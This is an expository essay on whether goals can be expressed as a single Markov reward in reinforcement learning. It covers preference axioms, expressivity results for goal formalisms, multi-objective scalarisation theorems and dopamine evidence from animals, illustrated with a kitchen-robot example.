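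Alice also has to know which kitchen Bob will work in. For some tasks, one reward expresses the task in one kitchen and a different reward expresses it in another, but no single reward expresses it in both. If she can list the possible kitchens, the algorithm can search for a reward that expresses the task in all of them.

In a small learning test, Abel and colleagues used a grid in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two acceptable policies that were extremely cautious near a fire, and let the algorithm design a reward for them. On average over 50 runs, Q-learning, a common trial-and-error algorithm, found an acceptable policy quickly with this reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because it was based on the policies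 the agent was supposed to find.

### Four axioms about preferences

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a list of good policies, because that leaves an intelligent agent nothing to work out. They define a goal by preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. The environment determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to find a policy that leads to good ones. At each time step, a policy has produced a lottery over the possible histories up to that step. One policy counts as better than another if, from some step onwards, its lottery always ranks higher under the goal.

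The first four of their five axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The kitchen robot's owner would have to satisfy all of them:

1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent. For example, she must be able to compare a spotless kitchen and a broken cup with a dirty kitchen and no breakages.
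2. **Transitivity.** If she likes a deep clean at least as much as a quick wipe, and a quick wipe at least as much as no cleaning, she likes a deep clean at least as much as no cleaning.
3. **Independence.** Mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one she prefers. If she prefers a clean counter to a clean floor, she also prefers "heads a clean counter, tails a power cut" to "heads a clean floor, tails a power cut".
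4. **Continuity.** If she prefers a clean counter to a dirty one, and a dirty one to a house fire, there is some probability of fire at which she is indifferent between a dirty counter and a gamble between a clean counter and a fire.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except that we can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number.

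The four axioms guarantee that a reward exists. Let u be the utility of a history, and let the reward at each step be the amount by which that step changed u. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that came before, so a machine with limited memory may be unable to calculate it, and guaranteeing a Markov reward requires one more axiom.

### The fifth axiom

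Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the lottery A with step t placed in front of it. Bowling and colleagues call their fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. It requires that, for every step t and all lotteries A and B,

[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

Here ~ means "is exactly as good as", the fractions are probabilities, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can differ from one step to another. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

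u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

This means that putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step, but can't reverse which is better. If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures the step delays.

For example, suppose a robot can either finish scrubbing a pan, which has a utility of 9, or put away a cup, which has a utility of 2. If a step with a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9 comes first, the utilities become −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. The difference shrinks from 7 to 6.3, which is 0.9 × 7.

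The proof that the five axioms are equivalent to a Markov reward is short. The first four give a utility u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Define the reward r(t) as the utility of a history containing only step t. Now let B be the empty history in the fifth axiom. Since u(t·B) is then r(t) and u(B) is 0, we get

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the rule for computing a return backwards. Applying it repeatedly gives the utility of a whole history as a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on its own step.

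In the other direction, suppose that utilities follow this rule and rank lotteries by their expected value. The first four axioms then hold by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For the fifth, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom. A later version of the paper comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

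### The discount becomes part of the goal

In most reinforcement learning, the designer picks one discount rate for every step. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the preferences determine the discount, which can vary from step to step. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the agent adds up rewards without discounting. If it is always 0.9, the result is the ordinary discounted return. If it is 0 for a step such as switching off for the night, nothing after that step counts, which divides the agent's experience into separate episodes.

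The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward exists for an algorithm with one fixed discount rate. An owner could satisfy all five axioms while caring about delay when guests are waiting and hardly at all overnight. The robot's designer can send it the discount along with the reward, or multiply each reward by the earlier discounts before sending it. The second option leaves the robot's interface unchanged, but the number it receives at each step then depends on the steps before.

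An earlier axiom by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh is slightly more permissive, requiring only that a past step never change which of two futures is better. Bowling and colleagues show that this axiom corresponds to their own result with discounts above 1 allowed, so later rewards can count for more.

### Adding history to the state

The two-cloth task violates the fifth axiom. If the red cloth is used on the counter, the owner prefers blue on the floor, but if blue is used on the counter, she prefers red on the floor. Changing the first cloth reverses her preference about the second, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

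The owner can easily fix this by making the robot's state also record which cloth it last used, and giving 1 point whenever the robot cleans the floor with the other cloth. The reward is then Markov, and the robot can learn either acceptable pattern. Defenders of the reward hypothesis can therefore argue that this counterexample results from a badly chosen state, not from a limit of reward.

The reply works well for tasks that need little memory. It becomes impractical if the robot has to remember everything, because 20 past choices between two cloths already give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Reward machines, small devices with a fixed number of internal states, keep only the part of the history that affects the reward, which for the cloths is one colour.

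The designer can also keep the memory outside the robot. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by applying the axioms to what the designer observes, which may be more than what the agent observes. Such a reward is Markov for the designer, but the robot may receive different rewards in situations that look identical to it.

A single reward can also express some goals about the total reward, such as keeping it within a certain range, if the agent adds the reward it has collected so far to its state. Abel and Ho describe work on such goals by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025).

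But adding history can't repair violations of some axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that wants a high average return but dislikes variance. Suppose it first receives 0 or 1 points at random and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Its score is the mean of its total points minus 4 times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives totals of 1 or 2 and a score of 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first result gives a total of exactly 1 and a score of 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first result, which Bowling and colleagues treat as a violation of the fifth axiom. The agent can still learn the best policy from an ordinary reward if the state includes that result.

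The same score also violates independence, and memory doesn't help with that. A sure total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the sure total. If each option is then given a 50% chance of being replaced by a sure total of 2, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.5. The second becomes a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 2, which scores 1.75 − 4 × 0.1875 = 1, so the agent's preference reverses. This may be a stronger objection to the goal than to the axiom, since the agent originally turned down a gamble that could never have left it worse off.

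### Which axiom a critic might drop

Critics rarely object to transitivity, because an agent with circular preferences would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so have no best choice among the three. They have better reasons to reject completeness, independence or continuity.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues focus on completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They call goods incommensurable if they have no common unit of value, as might be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Goods are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. They conclude that encoding a goal as a reward means rejecting both possibilities.

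Completeness requires that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, so only incomparability directly contradicts it. Someone with no common unit for safety and cleanliness can still rank every pair, for instance by always putting safety first. Turning a complete ranking into amounts on a single scale requires the other axioms, especially continuity.

Incomparability also differs from indifference. If the owner is indifferent between two evenings, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the improvement, the evenings may be incomparable. A designer could give them arbitrary rewards and still respect every comparison she does make, which is all the 2021 partial-ordering definition of a task requires. The robot would then act on comparisons she never made, which matters if she wants it to leave such choices to her.

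Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that completeness fails for living things. Evolution produces organisms suited to different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. That seems right, but it shows only that evolution provides no overall ranking of species. A particular grasshopper might still have complete preferences among the things it could do.

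Their argument about independence is more relevant to individual agents. They accept that having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and the state can include whatever changes the drives' weights. They think the difficulty lies in goals with limits, such as gathering as much food as possible while keeping risk below a set level.

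A constrained goal for the kitchen robot shows the problem. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one plate an evening on average:

| Option | Cleaning | Average plates broken | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | No |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Half careful, half rest | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half fast, half rest | 5 | 1 | Yes |

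The owner prefers careful cleaning to fast cleaning, because fast cleaning breaks too many plates. But when she mixes each with an equal chance of rest, both mixtures are allowed and the one with fast cleaning is better, which violates independence. The best policy is to flip a coin each evening between fast cleaning and rest, but no reward can make this policy score higher than both fast cleaning and rest. For example, if the owner deducts 5 points for each broken plate, fast cleaning and rest both score 0. The coin flip is then optimal, but so is cleaning fast every evening, which the owner forbids.

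This counts against the hypothesis only if the owner cares about the average. If she means that the robot must never break a second plate in one evening, the limit applies to each run, and a reward can penalise the second plate as long as the state records the first. Many of the bodily limits Hamidi and Deacon have in mind also apply to each run, because an animal dies when its own temperature gets too high, whatever the average is.

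*Three Dogmas* also cites the Allais paradox against independence. In one version, many people prefer a sure $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with nothing gives the second pair. Under independence, that replacement shouldn't change which option people prefer. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that how people behave is a separate matter from which goals they could rationally express. That reply works if the choices are mistakes, but not if people stand by them after seeing the conflict.

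A narrower form of independence is also possible. Some algorithms pay the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, measured by the entropy

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. With two equally good actions, an even coin flip has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, so the agent prefers flipping a coin to taking either action. Full independence forbids this, because a mixture of two equally good options must be exactly as good as each of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment and leaves out the agent's own randomness. The entropy bonus then follows from the axioms instead of breaking them.

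Dropping the continuity axiom allows one goal to take strict priority over another. For example, an owner might refuse any added risk of fire in exchange for a cleaner counter. *Beyond Scalar Rewards (2025)* develops an axiomatic framework for such lexicographic goals. Few people have priorities that strict, since nearly everyone who cooks at home accepts some risk of fire, but a designer might want a machine to have them.

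Independence seems to me the wrong word for a single target here, because the case against each axiom depends on the goal.

### Other ways to specify a goal

A designer who can't state a goal as a Markov reward can use another formalism. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves whether the first formalism can express every ranking of policies that the second can. It considers policies that depend only on the current state but may choose actions at random, and it assumes a constant discount rate for formalisms that have one.

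| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Use different cloths on the two surfaces |
| Reward machine | The same, but with a finite memory that can change the reward | Eventually leave the room, however long it takes |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the run is true | Some strict rankings of three policies |
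| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step | Do better in the first few minutes, with no later difference |
| Function of whole runs | Expected value of a number assigned to each run | Reach a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more |
| Function of several expected returns | Any formula that combines the returns into one number | Behave well in states the agent never reaches |

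The second row depends on a jump in the score when the robot's probability of leaving reaches zero. A robot that leaves with a probability of one in a million at each step will almost certainly leave eventually, so it fully achieves the goal and scores 1. If the probability is exactly zero, the robot never leaves and scores 0. The discounted return of a reward machine can't jump this way because it changes smoothly as the policy changes.

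Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. Markov rewards, temporal logic and average rewards each express some rankings that the other two can't. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. On the measure that Subramani and colleagues use, average reward does express some goals that Markov reward can't, but it also can't express some that Markov reward can, namely those that depend on how a run begins.

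Using a formalism further up the hierarchy often means giving up an axiom. Suppose an environment has finitely many possible runs, and policies matter only through the probabilities they give to those runs. Then any ranking of policies that a function of whole runs can't express violates continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore ask whether more expressive formalisms are much use to someone who accepts both axioms. Such a person would have to give up the 50% target, for example.

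Expressive formalisms can also be hard to use. A formalism with several rewards may need a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state before it can match every function of how often a policy makes each transition. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 400 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable to optimise in general, but they don't test this. Markov rewards remain the standard partly because dynamic programming can find the best policy for them efficiently by working backwards one step at a time.

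## Theorems on combining several objectives into one number

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes how a designer can try to turn several objectives into an ordinary reward in two steps. She first chooses a formula that turns a policy's list of returns into one score, then looks for a step-by-step reward whose expected return equals that score. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that both steps are always possible.

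Choosing the formula is often hard in practice. Roijers and colleagues imagine a planned train line that would spoil a beautiful view. The planners could put a price on the view, perhaps based on the fall in nearby house prices, but people find it easier to choose between actual plans than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance. The theorems mostly concern finding a matching reward, which can fail even when the designer knows exactly how she wants to balance her objectives.

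### Three policies and a weighted sum

Suppose a robot has one evening to tidy a kitchen and a living room, and its owner scores each room separately. Under policy A, the robot spends the whole evening in the kitchen and scores (10, 0). Under policy B, it spends the whole evening in the living room and scores (0, 10). Under policy C, it divides the evening between the rooms, loses time going back and forth, and scores (4, 4).

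One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal.

Now give the kitchen a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and the living room a weight of 1 − w. The weighted sums are

A: 10w  B: 10(1 − w)  C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The weighted scores of A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. No weights can make C the best. If C scored (6, 6), it would be the best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, because it would lie above the straight line joining A and B on a graph of the scores on the two objectives.

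An owner with guests in both rooms might still want C. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The company has customers for each mineral, so it may prefer the poorer site, even though no pair of prices would make that site the most valuable.

### What a coin flip changes

If the robot flips a coin each evening to choose between A and B, its average score is (5, 5), which dominates C. So if only averages matter and the robot may choose at random, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, and maximizing the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

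Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that this holds generally. Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the agent has to be deterministic, but when it may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this is because the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The set therefore has no dents where weighted sums could miss a policy like C.

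But the weights may not pick out the policy the designer wants. Any w above 0.5 selects A, and any w below 0.5 selects B. At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them score 5, so a learner could settle on A and never enter the living room. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that even in smoother problems, evenly spaced weights tend to produce policies that bunch in some places and leave gaps in others.

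Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. With an ideal of (10, 10) and weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B, 3 for C and 2.5 for the coin flip. The method therefore picks C if the robot has to be deterministic and the coin flip if it doesn't. It also gives the designer finer control. If she raises the kitchen's weight to 0.7, the best policy is to choose A on 70% of evenings.

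*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers scores that combine the averages of several objectives and improve whenever one average improves and the others stay the same. It proves that the best policy for such a score is a mixture of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives.

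### Averages or single evenings

On any one evening, the coin flip leaves a room untouched. Suppose the owner judges the robot by whichever room is worse off, so that her utility is u(x, y) = min(x, y). Writing G for the list of totals from one run and E for the average over chance, she could mean either of two things:

- **Utility of the expected return:** u(E[G]). Average each room's total over many evenings, then take the smaller average.
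- **Expected utility of the return:** E[u(G)]. Take the smaller total each evening, then average those.

| Policy | Average totals | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip is better on one criterion and C on the other. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the criteria agree whenever the utility is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the utility of the expected return when the user benefits from many runs, and the expected utility when the benefit comes from a single run. For example, a cleaning firm that reports yearly averages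 might accept the coin flip, but someone expecting guests tonight would not.

The owner with guests can express her preference as a scalar reward. She gives the robot no reward until the end of the evening, then a reward equal to the smaller of the two totals. C receives 4, and A, B and the coin flip all receive 0. This reward isn't Markov in the original state, because the reward for the same last action in the same place depends on the totals so far. Giving the smaller score at every step instead wouldn't work, since the robot tidies only one room at a time and the smaller score would always be 0, even under C. The *Practical Guide* explains that many standard learning methods no longer apply, because the utility of a whole run doesn't split into a part for the next step and a part for the rest.

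She can fix this by adding the running totals to the state. If each total is a whole number from 0 to 10, the robot has to distinguish up to 11 × 11 = 121 versions of every original state. With five rooms, there would be up to 11⁵ = 161,051 versions.

Extra memory within an evening doesn't help an owner who cares about averages. The coin flip always earns the average of the rewards for A and B, so no reward can make it beat both. She would have to treat a whole year as one run and base the reward at the end on the smaller yearly total. The robot could then alternate between the rooms without a coin.

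### When one Markov reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general answer for goals that depend on averages. They start with several Markov rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, J₂ and so on. They then ask whether one Markov reward, with the same environment and discount rate, would rank every policy in the same order. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does it. Four common rules fail the test except in special cases:

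| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By J₁, using J₂ only to break ties, and so on | Only the highest-priority reward that varies between policies matters, because each of the others is constant or gives the same ranking or its reverse |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the expected returns | The same reward gives the lowest return under every policy |
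| Satisficing | By how many returns reach their thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Constrained | By J₂ once J₁ reaches a threshold, and by J₁ until then | Every policy reaches the threshold, none exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies identically |

The proof again uses the discounted visit counts ρ(s, a), because every expected return is a linear function of them. Suppose a single reward R reproduces the ranking. If two policies have the same J₁, J₂ and so on, the rule ranks them equally, so R must give them equal returns. Skalse and Abate show that the set of achievable counts is large enough to extend this to any change in the counts that leaves all the J's fixed, including changes too large for any policy to make. R's return must also stay fixed under these changes. By a standard result in linear algebra, it must then be a weighted sum of the J's.

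In the two-room example, max-min scores A and B at 0 and the coin flip at 5. Any weighted sum that ties A and B also gives the coin flip the same score as each of them, so no weighted sum can rank the three options as max-min does.

Suppose the lexicographic rule gives the kitchen priority, and the robot can also rest, which scores (0, 0). If it follows A on 40% of evenings and rests on the others, it averages (4, 0). The rule ranks C above this mixture because they tie on the kitchen and C does better in the living room. But if A's share rises even slightly above 40%, the rule ranks the mixture above C. A weighted sum changes gradually with A's share, so if it scores C higher at 40%, it must still do so at shares slightly above 40%.

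Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each person in a group, and of the group as a whole, satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If the group is also indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

Ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, she can reward the robot for following it. But then she has to find that policy herself. Skalse and Abate also argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too.

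A cautious person might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve to the total. With a square root, the sure total is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate also prove that no Markov reward can incorporate such a curve when the discount rate is at least 0.5, because if two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant.

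This theorem assumes that any sequence of states could occur. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a reward can express a nonlinear combination of the objectives in some environments, such as one that branches like a tree and ends at the tips. Only one path leads to each final state there, so a Markov reward can depend on the whole history. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and her reward might not work in another one.

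### Several rewards with minimum levels

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies what a designer gains by keeping the rewards separate. The designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, then chooses several Markov rewards and a minimum expected return for each. A policy passes if it reaches every minimum.

This method can express the task of using different cloths on the counter and the floor, which defeats any single Markov reward. Let the first reward be +1 and the second −1 each time the robot uses the blue cloth. If γ is 0.9 and the robot starts at the counter, the first reward has these returns:

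- blue on both surfaces: 10
- blue on the counter only: about 5.3
- blue on the floor only: about 4.7
- red on both surfaces: 0

The first reward's return is a policy's discounted use of blue, and the second's is the negative of that. Miura sets minimums of 2 for the first return and −8 for the second, so a policy passes if its discounted use of blue is between 2 and 8. Only the two policies that use different cloths pass.

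Miura also proves that such rewards exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has visit counts that are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' counts. A single reward with a single minimum meets a stricter condition: it exists only when no weighted average of the acceptable counts equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. The cloth task fails the stricter condition because the two good policies and the two bad ones have the same average counts.

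If all the policies in question are deterministic, separate rewards are enough unless a good and a bad policy have identical counts. This is because a deterministic policy's counts are never a mixture of other counts. The designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, and often far fewer, but in a large environment even that could be too many to write down.

Vector rewards are therefore strictly more expressive than scalar ones, but they still can't express some tasks. Like a single reward, a list of rewards can't distinguish policies that differ only in places the robot never enters. Minimum levels also can't express the wishes of an owner who would accept A every evening or B every evening, but not a random mixture of the two, because the mixture reaches any minimum that both A and B reach.

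### What the extra expressiveness costs

Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more than scalar rewards, but reply that any goal that needs several numbers must violate at least one of their five axioms, because together the axioms guarantee a scalar Markov reward. They are right, but how much this counts against vector rewards depends on whether a reasonable person could reject the violated axiom.

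Max-min applied to averages violates independence, because A and B are equally good but their mixture is better. Suppose the owner applies it to a single evening. She prefers the coin flip, which scores 5, to C, which scores 4. If the coin comes up heads and the robot sets off for the kitchen, the plan now scores 0, so she wants the robot to switch to C. She can follow the plan she thought best only by ignoring her later judgement. The criterion is easier to defend over many evenings, because other evenings make up for the neglected room.

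Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages, such as one broken plate an evening, violate continuity as well as independence. In the earlier plate example, dividing evenings equally between fast cleaning and rest just meets the limit. The owner prefers this divided plan to careful cleaning, and careful cleaning to constant fast cleaning. By continuity, some blend of the divided plan and constant fast cleaning should be exactly as good as careful cleaning. But no blend is, because the divided plan alone is better than careful cleaning, and adding any more fast cleaning exceeds the limit and makes the plan worse.

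### Strict priorities

A lexicographic goal violates only the continuity axiom of expected utility. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of utilities compared in order of priority. His theorem doesn't determine how long the list is or how to build it from individual steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose earlier axiom allowed discounts above 1, address both questions with Adam Oberman in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

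They again require that a past event never change the ranking of possible futures, unless it ends the run. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

This looks like the ordinary rule for computing a return backwards, but u and r are lists and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so a higher-priority objective can affect the numbers for lower ones, but not the reverse.

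Two numbers are enough if there is a single kind of disaster and any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. In the kitchen, this might be a fire. The first number, u₁, is minus the probability of a fire. The second, u₂, measures how good the outcome is otherwise, with a fire counting as 0. For an event that doesn't end the run, the rule becomes

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

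The reward for each step is therefore weighted by the probability that the run stays safe. Suppose wiping the counter gives a reward of 2 and γ is 0.9. If the robot then uses a faulty stove, with a 10% risk of fire and a u₂ of 5, the plan is worth (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 5) = (−0.1, 6.3). If it rests instead, with no risk and a u₂ of 1, the plan is worth (0, 2.9). Resting wins because its first number is higher, and the second numbers matter only when the first are equal.

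A practical benefit of keeping independence is that a finite lexicographic problem always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point, as long as the discounts on the matrix's diagonal are below 1. Under a limit on averages instead, the agent may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts.

Under strict priority, if every available action carries a slightly different risk of fire, the robot will always choose the action with the lowest risk, and cleanliness will never affect its choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* cites earlier algorithms that allow some slack in each objective before moving to the next.

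The paper accepts that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose the fire risks of any two deterministic policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and their cleaning returns differ by at most 100. A penalty of more than 100,000 for a fire will then select the lexicographic optimum. The same penalty could fail in another kitchen where the risks are closer together.

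### Objectives with different discount rates

All the theorems that allow a weighted sum assume that the objectives share a discount rate. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that even simple addition can fail without this assumption.

In his example, a person chooses each day between work and play. Play gives 0.5 with a discount rate of 0.5, because future play matters little today. Work gives 0.3 with a discount rate of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

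| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person recalculates tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play for one more day. They put off work every day and end up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum. He also requires consistency over time, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's own ranking. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between two futures on each objective, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and γ the combined discount rate. If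 the same step comes before both futures, then

γ₁w₁Δ₁ + γ₂w₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

This gives γ = γ₁ for two futures that differ only on the first objective, and γ = γ₂ for two that differ only on the second. So a Markov reward can combine the objectives consistently only if their discount rates are equal. A designer could impose a common rate, but that would override how much some of the people the robot serves care about the future.

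Pitis's solution adds one number per objective to the agent's state, recording how much that objective has already been discounted. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.68, so the person now sticks to the plan. A scalar reward is again enough, provided it can depend on this record.

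Using the record also commits the person to the priorities they had at the start. After ten days, work counts about 357 times as much relative to play as it did on the first day, because (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357. If the objectives belong to two people who share a robot, the robot will eventually serve almost only the more patient person. Pitis therefore also proposes a version that gives up some consistency over time to treat later preferences more fairly.

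## Evidence from animals and brains

Both sides of the debate cite animals as evidence. Silver and colleagues explain a squirrel's abilities with a single reward, while Vamplew and colleagues argue that if intelligence needs vector rewards, evolved animals should show signs of having them. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release and that affects how others learn.

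### One number for better or worse than expected

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire more. Once a monkey had learned that a picture always came before the juice, the neurons fired at the picture and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate.

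This pattern matches the surprise term δ in reinforcement learning, which neuroscientists call reward prediction error. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1, fully expected juice gives 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 − 1 = −1. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how a positive error could change behaviour. Extra dopamine reaches the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, and strengthens connections that were active just before the reward.

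Many researchers took this as support for a scalar reward. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the theory treats reward as a quantity, so the error measures only how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. The anatomy also seemed to fit, because dopamine neurons branch widely and could broadcast one number to many circuits.

A prediction error isn't a reward. A fully expected meal produces no error, but it still feeds the animal. Vamplew and colleagues add that using one chemical, dopamine, for learning in many domains doesn't give an animal a single objective. Dopamine neurons could also release different amounts in different places.

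### Hunger, thirst, temperature and pain

Animals monitor their bodily needs separately. In mice, AgRP neurons become active when the animal lacks food, and other neurons respond to dehydration. Body temperature has its own sensors and control circuits, which can trigger shivering without learning. Animals need to respond to pain immediately but can tolerate hunger for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude from this difference in timing that a single reward signal couldn't combine pain and hunger.

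That conclusion seems too strong. A single reward signal could drop by 10 points at once for a burn and by a tenth of a point for each hour of hunger. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) presents a model in which deprivation increases the reward value of an outcome. In a simple version, discomfort is the sum of the squared shortages. The model tracks each need separately, but the learner receives one number as its reward, the drop in discomfort. A mouse that is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of food has a discomfort of 16 + 1 = 17. One unit of water reduces this to 10, for a reward of 7, while one unit of food reduces it to 16, for a reward of 1.

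Recent recordings partly support this picture. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water, then imaged individual dopamine neurons. In thirsty mice, 62% of 69 neurons responded to both tones, and in hungry mice, 72% of 84 did. The neurons' combined response was about 1.9 times as large to the water tone as to the food tone in thirsty mice, and about 1.6 times as large to the food tone as to the water tone in hungry mice. When the researchers activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice, the response to the food tone grew but the response to the water tone didn't.

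Dopamine neurons seem to value food and water on a common scale, with the relative value of each depending on the animal's needs. Vamplew and colleagues treat such changes in relative value as evidence against any single objective. But a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, so the dopamine evidence fits a scalar reward quite well.

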